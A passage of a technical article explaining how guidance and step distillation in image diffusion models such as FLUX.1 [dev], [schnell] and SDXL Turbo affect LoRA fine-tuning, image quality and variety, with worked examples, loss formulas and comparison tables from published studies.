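The other risk is that what the model learns at w = 1 won't carry over properly to w = 3.5. This can't happen in an undistilled model, because CFG amplifies whatever the network has learned. In the example of the face, it turns a rise of 0.4 into a rise of 1.4. In the student, the amplification happens inside the weights, and training at w = 1 doesn't measure the output at w = 3.5. That output could stay at 3.0, so that the new face appears only at low guidance. It could rise by only 0.4 to 3.4, giving a weak likeness, or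 by the full 1.4 to 4.4, as it would with CFG.

The mathematics does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. Some carry-over is very likely, because the network uses the same weights at every value of w, including those in the layers a LoRA changes. Only experiments can show how much carries over and whether it is enough.

In a small test described in *why lora preview images looks very different during training process*, the Hugging Face user adwad trained LoRAs of a character on the original [dev] at guidance 6, 3.5 and 1, for 100 steps each, and generated images with all of them at 3.5. The LoRA trained at 1 gave a clearly more consistent character and a stable face. This encouraging result fits the derivation and suggests that much of what the model learned at 1 carried over to 3.5. But it was one person's test on one character, judged by eye, so it doesn't show whether an undistilled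 model would have learned the face better still.

### Losing the prediction without the prompt

Ordinary CFG needs a prediction for the empty prompt to combine with the one for the actual prompt. A guidance-distilled student outputs only the combined result, and its loss does not require it to keep the two predictions separately available. The student may still handle empty prompts well if the developer included them in the distillation data, but otherwise its output for them could be unreliable.

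A user who applies ordinary CFG to [dev] without changing its guidance input also applies guidance twice. With the input at 3.5, the student outputs 3.0 for the prompt. Suppose it outputs the correct 0.2 for the empty prompt. Applying CFG at 3.5 then gives 0.2 + 3.5 × (3.0 − 0.2) = 10.0, the same as guiding the teacher at a strength of 12.25. To avoid this, the user has to set the guidance input to 1 before applying ordinary CFG. This works only if the student's output at w = 1 and its output for the empty prompt are both accurate, and it brings back the second network run that distillation was meant to avoid.

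Negative prompts disappear for the same reason. In an undistilled model, a user can steer away from blurry pictures by replacing the empty prompt in the CFG formula with "blurry". If the prediction for "blurry" is 0.6, the guided result becomes 0.6 + 3.5 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 2.0. In the distilled student, the subtraction is built in with the empty prompt, so there is no second place to enter text. A Manning book chapter on Flux describes the model's guidance as similar to CFG but without negative prompts.

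Researchers also lose some tools. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) applied one distillation method to several model families and found a modest performance gap on [dev]. It attributes part of the gap to the method's reliance on ordinary CFG, since [dev] has no explicit prediction without the prompt. The researchers had made almost no adjustments for FLUX, so more work might close some of the gap. Ziv and Sharif explain that some methods for removing unwanted concepts from a model also need predictions both with and without the prompt.

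Setting the guidance input to 0 may recover the missing prediction, because the CFG formula reduces to uncond at w = 0. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* runs [dev] this way and uses the result as the prediction without the prompt. Its sampling method improved most image scores on [dev], so the output at 0 is evidently useful. It may still be inaccurate, because a sampler can benefit from a rough estimate that would be a poor training target. Community projects have also tried to solve for the two lost predictions.

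### How much of the claim the mathematics supports

ashen0209, in *Flux-Dev2Pro*, the model card for one attempt to undo the distillation, argues that LoRAs trained on [dev] often turn out badly because ordinary training, which leaves out the guidance distillation, diverges from the way the model was originally trained. The derivation supports this for any guidance value well above 1. At a value of 1 the argument is much weaker, since the two kinds of training then have nearly the same target, provided that the student's prediction there is accurate.

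Nothing in the mathematics supports the stronger claim, made by many users, that nobody could properly fine-tune the model at all. The student has all its weights, and training can change any of them. Distillation may not have changed the weights much. Meng and colleagues needed only 3,000 updates, each on 512 examples, to guidance-distil Stable Diffusion, although the figure for [dev] could be quite different.

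*Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) gives a practical counterexample, in which [dev] was trained further with w drawn at random between 0 and 8. For each example, the student and its teacher, the original [dev], received the same w, so the output and the target contained the same amount of guidance. In under 24 hours on one data-centre GPU, the model learned to make images in 3 steps instead of 32. [dev] can therefore learn substantially new behaviour at guidance values far from 1, although here it learned from the original model rather than from new photographs.

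A user could in principle do the same with new images by adding the missing guidance to the flow-matching target:

target = (x1 − x0) + (w − 1)(cond − uncond)

At w = 3.5 the average of this target is 1.0 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 3.0, which the student already outputs, so training would no longer weaken the guidance. But the user needs cond and uncond to compute the target. The teacher is private, so it can't supply them, and the student's outputs at w = 1 and w = 0 are only as accurate as the distillation made them.

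Even training at the wrong guidance value damages the model gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that each update at w = 3.5 closes 1% of the gap between the output and the average target. After 50 updates, the output has fallen from 3.0 to about 2.2, and most viewers might notice only slightly weaker images. After 500 updates, it is about 1.01, and almost all the guidance is gone. The real rate depends on the learning rate, the images and the method, but this pattern could help explain why some people trained small LoRAs on [dev] without trouble while others found that long runs ruined it, even if both used the same setting.

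A model that has lost its guidance in this way may still have learned the new material very well, so it can pass the first of the three tests and fail the third. The user can restore guidance with ordinary CFG, which requires a second network run per step. This works only if the model can still predict without the prompt, or relearns to do so from training examples with the prompt blanked out. Some community projects deliberately removed the built-in guidance and used CFG instead, accepting a slower model in exchange for one they could train in the ordinary way.

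## How step distillation affects later training

Step distillation conflicts with ordinary fine-tuning more directly than guidance distillation does. A user of FLUX.1 [dev] can set the guidance input to 1, which brings the model's output close to the ordinary training target. Few-step models usually have no such setting. They have learned to reach a finished image in a few large steps, whereas ordinary training teaches averaged predictions that work only in small steps.

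### Adversarial diffusion distillation

*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind SDXL Turbo, known as ADD. It uses three networks. The student generates the images and starts as a copy of a pretrained diffusion model. The teacher is a pretrained diffusion model with fixed weights. The discriminator scores how real an image looks, using small trainable layers on top of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network whose weights are also fixed.

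Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a real image and add noise at one of four fixed levels, the highest of which is pure noise.
2. Run the student once to produce a complete image.
3. Score the real image and the student's image, and adjust the discriminator to widen the gap between them.
4. Add fresh noise to the student's image and run the teacher once to remove it.
5. Adjust the student so that its image scores higher and comes closer to the teacher's version.

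The student's loss has two terms:

loss = adversarial loss + 2.5 × distillation loss

The adversarial loss is minus the sum of the discriminator's scores for the student's image. The distillation loss is the squared difference between the student's image and the teacher's version, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. Step 4 adds noise because the teacher was trained on noisy images and would be unreliable on a clean one.

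The discriminator has its own loss, which for each score is

max(0, 1 − score of real image) + max(0, 1 + score of generated image)

This loss reaches zero once real images score above 1 and generated ones below −1. A further penalty keeps the scores from changing too sharply with small changes in the features.

The adversarial loss makes one-step images sharp. A blurred average of several photographs is easy to tell from a real photograph, so the student can't reduce this loss by averaging. Sauer and colleagues tested each loss on a smaller model using FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). The adversarial loss alone gave 20.8, the distillation loss alone gave 315.6, and the two together gave 20.6. Adding the distillation loss also made images match their prompts slightly better. A student that started from random weights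 instead of pretrained ones collapsed, with an FID of 293.6, so the method relies heavily on what the original model had learned.

### Moving to latent space

DINOv2 works on pixels, while SDXL works on compressed latents. Training therefore required decoding the student's latents into pixels before DINOv2 could score them, which took a lot of memory and time. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), a paper on a competing method, suggests that this is why SDXL Turbo supports only 512 by 512 pixels.

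*Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer method, LADD, that replaces DINOv2 with the teacher as the basis of the discriminator. The training program adds noise to the student's latent and runs the teacher on it, and small trainable layers score the teacher's internal features. These features mostly describe the picture's overall structure at high noise and its texture at low noise, so the researchers could adjust the balance by choosing the noise levels. Because the latents don't have to be decoded, training at around a megapixel becomes practical.

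LADD also replaced the real training images with images that the teacher had generated at a fixed CFG strength. Generated images tend to fit their prompts better. On one automatic measure of fit, photographs from a standard dataset averaged 0.29, and Stable Diffusion 3's images for the same prompts averaged 0.35. With these images the distillation loss no longer helped, so the researchers dropped it and kept only the adversarial loss. The student also learns the effect of CFG from the teacher's images, so it runs without CFG.

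The resulting model, SD3-Turbo, was trained at noise levels of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In the paper's preference tests, it matched its teacher's image quality in 4 steps to the teacher's 50, but followed prompts slightly less well.

### What is undisclosed about FLUX.1 [schnell]

Black Forest Labs made [schnell] with LADD, but Ziv and Sharif point out that the company has not disclosed the teacher or the full recipe. It has not said which weights the student started from, whether guidance distillation was a separate stage, or what images it used.

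All six LADD authors also co-wrote the FLUX.1 Kontext paper, so the company had the expertise to change the method. The Kontext paper reports training Kontext [pro], which the company sold through its API, with flow matching followed by LADD. A paid [pro] model can therefore be step-distilled too, although we can't infer from this how the company trained the original FLUX.1 [pro].

Without the teacher, researchers cannot measure exactly what distillation changed in [schnell]. Ziv and Sharif had to distil their own few-step student from [dev] to get a FLUX pair with a known teacher. Users also cannot repeat the original distillation on new images, which would be the most obvious way to teach the model new material without losing speed.

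### Distribution matching distillation

Many current fast models use distribution matching distillation (DMD), which Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*. DMD compares the estimates of two diffusion models. One is the frozen teacher. The other, which we can call the tracker, trains continually on the student's own output. The training program adds noise to an image from the student, and both models estimate the clean image. The student then moves its output in the direction

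teacher's estimate − tracker's estimate

which makes the output more like the teacher's images and less like the student's current ones.

Suppose that images are single numbers, −1 or +1 with equal chance, but that 90% of the student's images are +1. Given a noisy value of 0, which could equally well have come from either image, the teacher estimates 0. The tracker estimates 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The teacher's estimate minus the tracker's is −0.8, so the student shifts towards producing −1 more often.

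The original method still missed some kinds of image, so it needed an extra loss that compared the student's output with images the teacher had made from the same noise. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* that making these images for SDXL would take about 700 days on one data-centre GPU. Their second version, DMD2, dropped this loss. It updated the tracker five times for each student update, added a discriminator that learned from real images, and supported four-step generation.

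Developers have had to adapt DMD to their own models. The *Z-Image* report describes early attempts to distil a model that needed about 100 network runs per image. The results lost fine detail and had shifted colours. Z-Image-Turbo uses a revised method, Decoupled DMD, with reinforcement learning.

*Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble distilling an Alibaba model from 80 network runs to 4. A student trained only on text-heavy material gave the worst results overall. Even on images containing text, it scored 2.64, compared with 3.76 for a student trained only on portraits. When a student learned throughout from a teacher that had been through reinforcement learning, its pictures gradually became distorted. A user who fine-tunes an undistilled model and then distills it for speed can't count on a standard recipe working the first time.

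### Why ordinary fine-tuning brings back the blur

The example with images at −1 and +1 also shows why few-step ability fades under ordinary training. Assume that the noise follows a standard bell curve centred on 0. Given the mixture z at noise level s, the best possible estimate of the image under the flow-matching loss is

estimate = tanh((1 − s)z / s²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 at 0. The matching velocity is (z − estimate) / s.

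At s = 1 the estimate is 0 whatever the noise, so a single step produces the blur described earlier. Extra steps help. If the noise is 0.8, two equal steps land on 0.66 and four land on 1.00. Real pictures need more than four because they involve many such choices, some of which stay open until the noise level is low. Frans, Hafner and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models* that one-step generation fails whenever the data contain several distinct kinds of image, even if the model has the lowest possible flow-matching loss.

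A one-step student might instead turn any positive noise into +1 and any negative noise into −1, so noise of 0.8 becomes +1 in a single step. This rule produces both images and never produces a blur.

Now suppose that a user fine-tunes this student with the ordinary loss, on exactly the same two images. Training pairs images and noise at random, so noise of 0.8 comes with the image +1 half the time and with −1 the other half. At s = 1 the flow-matching error is simply (output − image)². The student's output of +1 has an error of 0 in half the cases and 4 in the rest, an average of 2. An output of 0 has an error of 1 every time. More generally,

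average loss = output² + 1

which is lowest at 0. Training therefore halves the loss by replacing a sharp image with a blur, and the user sees the loss fall while the one-step images get worse. The damage builds up gradually, as it does with built-in guidance.

The conflict is strongest at high noise. At a low noise level such as s = 0.25, a mixture made from the image +1 typically lies near 0.75, where the ordinary estimate is 1.00. The student and the ordinary loss agree there, so training has little to change. Fine-tuning should therefore do the most damage to the early, high-noise steps, which determine the picture's layout.

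ADD and LADD train their students at only four noise levels, while ordinary fine-tuning draws levels from the whole range. Most updates therefore adjust the student's output at levels it wasn't trained on and doesn't use in four-step sampling. The student uses the same weights at every level, so these updates also change its output at the four levels it does use. *SelfLift* (2026), a paper on speeding up few-step models further, similarly describes such models as having specialised behaviour at a few noise levels that standard training may disrupt.

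The averaging argument is weaker for very small training sets. If each caption belongs to only one photograph, the average for that caption is the photograph itself, and a model that memorised it could produce it sharply in one step. But few people train a LoRA to reproduce its training photographs. Before a model memorises individual pictures, it probably learns what they have in common, and averaging can still blur its output at that stage.

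### Training images and the model's own images

Ordinary fine-tuning also trains the student on inputs that differ from those it receives when generating images. In training, the input is always a real image from the training set mixed with noise. During generation, the first step starts from pure noise, and every later step builds on the student's own earlier output. SD3-Turbo, for example, predicts a complete image, adds a smaller amount of noise to it and predicts again.

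The difference matters mainly because the student's intermediate images are not as good as photographs. For example, if fine-tuning has weakened the first step, that step might produce a slightly blurred face. The second step then receives a noisy blurred face, but fine-tuning has only trained it on noisy sharp ones. It may treat the blur as part of the picture and keep it.

Yin and colleagues identified this problem in distillation itself. Earlier few-step students, including those made with ADD and LADD, learned from noisy images that they had not generated, and the mismatch reduced their quality. DMD2 runs the student for several steps during training and trains it on the half-finished images it produces. *Decoupled DMD* (2025), the paper on the method later used for Z-Image-Turbo, describes the same technique. Fine-tuning such a model on photographs with added noise reintroduces the mismatch.

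Jiang and colleagues argue that a many-step model can tolerate some mismatch because later steps correct earlier mistakes. In the one-number example, if an error leaves an ordinary model at z = 0.4 instead of 0.75 when s = 0.25, its estimate is still 1.00, and the remaining steps bring it back to the right image. A one-step student has no later steps to correct a mistake. A four-step student has a few, but its last step starts at s = 0.25, and the network's prediction there becomes the finished picture. With 50 equal steps, the last one starts at s = 0.02, so a mistake in that prediction can change the picture very little.

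Few-step students may also be more sensitive to any change in their weights. Ziv and Sharif made small random changes to the weights or to the noisy input and measured how much the predicted velocity changed.

| Few-step model | Compared with | Sensitivity to input | Sensitivity to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | 4.8 times | 4.4 times |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
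| Ziv and Sharif's own student | FLUX.1 [dev] | 1.0 times | 1.1 times |

The few-step models were especially sensitive near pure noise, where ordinary models were least sensitive. From the example, we would expect this for changes to the input. As the noise goes from just below 0 to just above it, the one-step student has to switch from −1 to +1, while the ordinary model's estimate stays at 0.

The result for SD3.5 Large Turbo is the most useful because its teacher is known. The larger figure for [schnell] may partly reflect other differences from [dev]. Fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, so a model twice as sensitive to random changes need not lose quality twice as fast when fine-tuned. Ziv and Sharif made the third student with a lighter method based on consistency between long and short steps. Its result suggests that sensitivity depends on the distillation method, not just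 the number of steps.

The damage caused by the averaged target is hard to separate from the damage caused by the unfamiliar inputs. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, with the training data fixed, quality held up much better when the training target came from the model's own predictions instead of the photographs. Letting the student generate its own inputs improved the results further. This suggests that the target does much of the harm, although both contribute. In *Salvation Lies Within*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also attribute the damage to unfamiliar inputs, but they cite earlier work for this explanation. They avoid the problem by describing styles in the prompt instead of training the model.

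### Losing speed and failing to learn

Users who say that a few-step model can't be fine-tuned may mean that training destroys its speed or that the model doesn't learn the new material. The theory quite clearly predicts that the model will lose its speed, because the ordinary training loss is lower for a blurred one-step output than for a sharp one. It gives much less reason to expect that the model won't learn.

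Suppose the user's new images lie at 4 and 6. Ordinary training moves the student's output for a pure-noise input towards their average, 5, which is a blur of the new images. The same training also teaches the model to distinguish 4 from 6 at lower noise levels, so it should reach one or the other if sampled with enough steps. The model would then have learned the new images but lost the ability to generate them in a few steps, so it would pass the first of the three tests and fail the third.

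Jiang and colleagues also expect a model to lose the behaviour that made few-step sampling work as it learns a new concept. In their DreamBooth-style runs, likeness improved while four-step quality fell, as they expected, but plain fine-tuning in the same study improved likeness much less than these runs did.

Distillation could still make learning harder. If the student is more sensitive than the teacher to weight changes, a learning rate that suits the teacher may be too high for the student, and a lower rate would slow learning. A LoRA also has limited capacity, and some of it may go towards undoing the distillation instead of learning a face. Community training adapters are meant to separate these two jobs.

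The student may also have lost some of the teacher's knowledge. *SDXL-Lightning* notes that adversarial training alone doesn't force a student to cover everything the teacher can generate. In the one-number example, a student that always produced +1 could still pass the discriminator's realism check. Fine-tuning would then have to reteach the missing image, whereas in an undistilled model it would only have to adjust an image the model could already produce.

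Fine-tuning may sometimes seem to have failed when the model has only lost its ability to make good images in a few steps. A user who previews a LoRA only at four steps may mistake a blurred face for a poor likeness, even when the model has learned the face well.

There is also some direct evidence that distillation leaves much of a model's internal structure intact. Sauer and colleagues trained a LoRA on the undistilled Stable Diffusion 3 to make its images more appealing to people, then distilled the improved model. Applying the same LoRA again to the distilled model improved its images further, adding detail and fixing hands. This could not have worked if distillation had thoroughly rearranged the weights. But the LoRA made a general improvement, which the distilled model had already partly inherited, and that is probably easier to transfer than a particular person's face.

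### Why long training should restore a slow model

The best solution to the flow-matching loss depends on the training data, not on the starting weights. An undistilled model and a few-step student trained for long enough on the same images should therefore move towards the same predictions. Because those predictions are averages, generating an image from them takes many steps, so the student should eventually become an ordinary slow model again.

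The restored model should also lose its built-in guidance, as FLUX.1 [dev] does, so it would need ordinary CFG. An image that once took 4 network runs might then take 60 to 100.

In between, the model may be poor at every setting, with four-step images already blurred and predictions at the unused noise levels still too inaccurate for 30 steps. A user who stops here could easily conclude that the model is untrainable, when more training would have made it usable at a higher step count. The theory does not predict how long this stage lasts. A LoRA may also be unable to get through it, since it can make only limited changes to each layer.

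The training images determine what kind of slow model results. Millions of varied pictures could restore a general model, but 25,000 anime pictures would more likely produce a slow anime model that has lost much of its ability to draw other things. An undistilled model trained on the same anime pictures might lose that ability too.

A model can in principle learn to predict both the average direction and the long jump. Frans and colleagues gave their network the desired step size as an extra input. For very small steps, it learned the ordinary averaged velocity from real images. For larger steps, it learned to match the result of two of its own steps of half the size. The same network could then generate images in one step or in 128, and training it took only about 16% more compute than training an ordinary model. They trained it from scratch on faces and on a standard set of labelled photographs;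 it was not a large text-to-image model. The conflict in released few-step models thus comes from using the same output for both tasks, with no input to indicate which one the user wants.

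## How distilled models compare with their teachers in quality and variety

A distilled model may also be a weaker starting point for fine-tuning than its teacher. Its images could look worse, fit their prompts less well, or vary less for the same prompt. A student's individual images are often about as good as its teacher's, and sometimes better, but most few-step students have lost a good deal of variety.

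### Guidance distillation

The main evidence on guidance distillation is a comparison of FLUX.1 [pro] and [dev] from August 2024. Black Forest Labs had about 800 people choose between images from different models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Out of the Black Forest* (2024), and reported the results as Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

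expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| | [pro] | [dev] | Gap | Expected share for [pro] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 1060 | 1044 | 16 | 52.3% |
| Prompt following | 1048 | 1035 | 13 | 51.9% |
| Lettering | 1068 | 1038 | 30 | 54.3% |

[pro] would beat [dev] in about 52 of 100 comparisons of visual quality. Few users would notice this difference, although the gap in lettering is somewhat larger.

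Distillation may not explain the whole gap, because Black Forest Labs had not disclosed the size of [pro], which could be a larger model. But the ratings may also understate the gaps. In the ADD paper, which the company's chief executive co-wrote, Sauer and colleagues started every model at 1,000 points and let each vote move a rating by less than one point. If Black Forest Labs did the same and collected too few votes, the ratings would have stayed closer together than the raters' preferences justified.

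The article reports that on a public leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, [pro] ranked first, [dev] second and [schnell] fifth, behind Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Large. It gives no Elo rating for [schnell].

These ratings are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs reported that FLUX 3 Image Klein rated 91 Elo points above FLUX.2 [klein] 9B in text-to-image generation, equivalent to winning about 63% of comparisons. Ratings from separate tests are only roughly comparable, but two years of progress seem to have mattered much more than guidance distillation. The announcement compares the new model with its competitors and its predecessor, but does not rate its base version against its distilled one.

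### Step distillation

How a few-step model compares with its teacher depends heavily on how many steps it takes. Sauer and colleagues compared SDXL Turbo with SDXL on 100 prompts from PartiPrompts, a public test set. They recruited raters through the survey platform Prolific and collected about four votes per comparison. SDXL Turbo's four-step images beat SDXL's 50-step images on visual quality and prompt following. At one step, SDXL Turbo beat every model in the test except SDXL.

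The researchers ran this test at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank SDXL's larger images to fit. This removed some of the fine detail that SDXL users normally see, so the student compared more favorably in this test than it would in everyday use.

SD3-Turbo matched its teacher's image quality at four steps. To compare them, Sauer and colleagues used 128 prompts, generated four images per prompt with each model, and again collected about four votes per prompt. With about 500 votes per question, the margin of error is at least 4 percentage points, so the models could still differ slightly in quality. SD3-Turbo followed prompts slightly less well than its teacher. Some of its images merged separate objects, put things in the wrong place or included something the prompt excluded.

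Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, ran a harder test of few-step models, comparing each model at a single step with the corresponding many-step model at 25 steps. They used 300 prompts, three images per prompt and three raters per pair, and allowed raters to declare a tie. The score is the percentage of votes for the one-step model minus the percentage for the many-step model, so 0 means that both received equal shares of the votes.

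| One-step model | 25-step model | Visual fidelity | Structure | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | −36.6 | −24.4 | −2.8 |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | SD3.5 Large | −94.4 | −30.1 | −20.4 |
| SDXL Turbo | SDXL | −80.1 | −14.9 | −1.2 |
| SDXL-DMD2 | SDXL | −9.3 | −16.8 | −4.6 |
| SDXL-Lightning | SDXL | −7.7 | −15.1 | −17.4 |

If there were no ties, a score of −36.6 would mean that raters chose [schnell] in about 32% of comparisons and [dev] in about 68%. This is a visible loss, though [schnell] followed prompts almost as well as [dev]. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step distillation, because [dev] is itself a distilled model and may not be the teacher of [schnell].

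The two worst scores for visual fidelity are a poor guide to normal use. SD3.5 Large Turbo was tested at one step, but Stability AI designed it for four. SDXL Turbo made images of 512 by 512 pixels here while SDXL made them at 1024 by 1024, and raters could easily have seen the difference in detail. The last two rows suggest that even a one-step model can come fairly close to its teacher.

More recent tests use AI judges. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5 rate images for 1,800 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, based on both how well they matched the prompt and whether they had visible defects. Each cell in the table gives the Gemini score, then the GPT score.

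| Model | Network runs | All prompts | Text-heavy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Base | 80 | 3.41 / 4.09 | 3.08 / 3.73 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | 80 | 3.74 / 4.26 | 3.41 / 3.88 |
| Qwen-Image-Flash | 4 | 3.65 / 4.16 | 3.14 / 3.76 |

The student scored higher than the base teacher with a twentieth of the network runs. But it had also learned from a second teacher, a version improved by reinforcement learning, during the last of its four steps. It scored about 0.1 points lower than that stronger teacher overall, and 0.12 to 0.27 lower on text-heavy prompts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge minor flaws in its lettering and some leftover noise.

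Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, compared five distilled models, including SD3.5 Large Turbo and Z-Image-Turbo, with many-step models on four automatic benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly measure whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. When scored on one image per prompt, every distilled model beat its teacher on every benchmark.

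Step distillation seems to reduce the quality of individual images little or not at all when a model runs at the number of steps it was designed for. Quality drops most for fine lettering and complicated prompts. With only a single step, the loss is usually visible, and in some models it is severe.

### Who ran the tests and what they rewarded

Most of these scores come from the companies that made the students. Lin and colleagues at ByteDance were presenting their own one-step method, so they had a reason to test competing models at one step. Wang and colleagues at Rice University and Apple had less at stake, since neither institution developed any of the five pairs.

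Preference tests also reward popular looks. In both of Stability AI's studies, raters had to choose the image that was "of higher quality and aesthetically more pleasing". In the SDXL Turbo study, they made this choice without seeing the prompt. A model that makes every picture sharp, well lit and conventional should do well, even if it is bad at the grainy snapshots or awkward drawings that a particular user wants.

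A student can also beat its teacher by avoiding a flaw in the teacher's usual output. Sauer and colleagues credit their adversarial loss with more realistic fur, fabric and skin, which SDXL tends to make too smooth. Lin and colleagues' one-step model scored +37.2 for visual fidelity against its 25-step original. They attribute this to CFG, which often made the original's images over-exposed and artificial-looking, whereas the one-step model was trained on real images without CFG. Raters had good reason to prefer the look of its images, but this doesn't show that it could draw more things, and it scored −13.1 for structure and −8.1 for prompt following.

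### Loss of variety

A student can win a single-image test by concentrating on a few safe pictures. To detect this, Wang and colleagues borrowed a measure called pass@k from research on code generation. It gives the chance that at least one of k images for a prompt passes an automatic check. If a single image passes with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over all prompts.

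Suppose a test has two prompts. The student passes the first 90% of the time and never passes the second, while the teacher passes each 40% of the time. With one image per prompt, the student scores 45% on average and the teacher 40%. With eight images per prompt, counting a prompt as passed if any image passes, the student scores 50% and the teacher 98%. The usual single-image test would rank the student first, even though it always fails the second prompt.

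Wang and colleagues generated 256 images per prompt with each model. For benchmarks with graded scores, they compared the best score among the images counted. As they counted more images, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved LCM-SDXL, a student trained to follow its teacher's path from noise to image in fewer steps. The other four students were trained at least partly on evaluations of their finished images.

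They also measured variety, using three prompts that SD3.5 Large and SD3.5 Large Turbo both got right every time. They made 100 images per prompt with each model and measured how far apart the images were using CLIP, a network that compares image content. The average distance was 2.5 to 3.4 times larger for the teacher, SD3.5 Large. This is good evidence that step distillation reduced the variety, because Stability AI's pair is one of the closest to a clean comparison.

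Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found a smaller loss of variety using a different measure and student, a four-step version of SDXL made with DMD2. They generated 100 images for each of five prompts and measured the average visual distance between pairs. This distance fell 22%, from 0.337 for SDXL to 0.264 for the student. The loss was 32% for "sunset beach" but only about 10% for "Van Gogh art". FID, which also reflects variety across many prompts, worsened from 12.74 to 15.52, while images matched their prompts about as well as before. Five prompts are too few to give a reliable average, and the percentages can't be compared directly with the CLIP distances.

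Developers also acknowledge that distillation reduces variety. Sauer and colleagues write that SDXL Turbo's added realism comes with slightly less variety. In its model card for FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base, Black Forest Labs claims "Higher output diversity than the distilled models." The company was promoting the base version, but its claim fits the independent measurements.

### Guidance, distillation method and variety

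Guidance reduces variety, so distilling it into a student might by itself make the student less varied. Wang and colleagues separated this effect from that of the distillation method by training several four-step students from FLUX.1 [dev]. With the guidance input fixed at 3.5, the student trained with DMD2 lost variety as training continued, and the one trained with ADD was much less varied than the teacher throughout. A third student, trained with MeanFlow, kept its variety almost unchanged. MeanFlow trains the student to match the teacher's average velocity over a long step, without scoring the finished images. The DMD2 student also lost variety at a guidance of 1, though higher guidance made the loss worse.

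Step distillation therefore doesn't have to reduce variety much, at least in this experiment. But SDXL Turbo, SD3.5 Large Turbo, FLUX.1 [schnell] and Z-Image-Turbo were all distilled with methods from the ADD or DMD families, which did reduce it.

Guidance distillation should reduce variety only as much as the guidance it copies. On SD3.5 Large, an undistilled model, Wang and colleagues found that a CFG strength of 7 gave the best score for single images on one benchmark. As they counted more images, 3.5 soon scored higher than 7, and eventually even 1 did. With [dev] on the same benchmark, a guidance of 3.5 scored higher than 1 however many images they counted, so its usual setting seems to do little harm by this measure.

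It is less clear whether [dev] produces less varied images than [pro]. Black Forest Labs (2024) advertised "output diversity" as a strength of [pro], but mainly to present it as the best model in the family. The two models may also differ in more than distillation.

How much the lost variety matters also depends on how people use the model. In the FLUX experiment, the ADD student did better than its teacher with up to 16 images per prompt and worse with 32. The student needs 128 network runs to make 32 images, and the 50-step teacher could finish only two images in that many runs. Someone who wants one good picture quickly may still be better off with the student, unless they want a picture that it never produces.

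### Whether the student has forgotten what it no longer draws

For fine-tuning, it matters whether the missing pictures have disappeared from the student's weights or the student just rarely produces them. Gandikota and Bau found that few-step students determine most of a picture's composition in their first step, while SDXL takes about 30% of its steps to do so. They then used SDXL for the first step and the DMD2 student for the other three. Variety rose from 0.264 to 0.350, slightly above SDXL's, and an image still took 0.64 seconds, compared with 9.22 for SDXL.

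SDXL supplied the composition in that test, so the student may only have filled in the details. A second test is more informative because it used the student alone. The researchers skipped the student's first step and ran the other three. FID improved from 15.52 to 10.12, better than SDXL's 12.74, and the images matched their prompts as well as before, though they lost some fine detail and coherence. The student could evidently produce a wider range of images than it normally did, so its first step, rather than missing knowledge, caused much of the loss of variety.

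This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train such a model, but it comes from one SDXL student, and FID on everyday photographs is a poor measure of how well a model handles rare subjects or unusual styles. None of these tests involved training the models on new material, so a student with less variety might still learn a new face as easily as its teacher.

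## Controlled experiments on fine-tuning distilled models

Three research teams have trained step-distilled models on new material, and all found that ordinary training made the few-step images blurry. Each team was presenting its own alternative and stood to benefit if ordinary training did badly, but the basic finding is probably right because they used different models, images and measures. It is much less clear whether the models failed to learn the new material or learned it but lost the ability to make good images in few steps.

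### Teaching a distilled model one subject

The most thorough of these experiments is *D-OPSD* (May 2026). Jiang and colleagues trained Z-Image-Turbo, an 8-step model, and the smaller FLUX.2 [klein], a 4-step model. They used LoRAs to teach each model 30 objects and pets and 10 styles, with a few images per subject. They trained each LoRA for 1,000 updates on one data-centre GPU.

They also trained LoRAs on the undistilled Z-Image. The table gives their results for the Z-Image pair. "Distance" is the distance to the target images (lower is better), "likeness" is the 1 to 4 rating in new scenes, and "quality" comes from the team's in-house rating model.

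| Training | Network runs per image | Distance | Likeness | Quality | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo, untrained | 8 | 0.237 | 1.00 | 3.51 | – |
| Ordinary training on Turbo | 8 | 0.221 | 1.33 | 2.42 | 5 |
| DreamBooth-style training on Turbo | 8 | 0.090 | 3.06 | 2.56 | – |
| PSO on Turbo | 8 | 0.057 | 3.33 | 3.34 | – |
| D-OPSD on Turbo | 8 | 0.082 | 3.33 | 3.80 | 9 |
| LoRA from Z-Image, used on Turbo | 8 | 0.159 | 1.85 | 3.61 | – |
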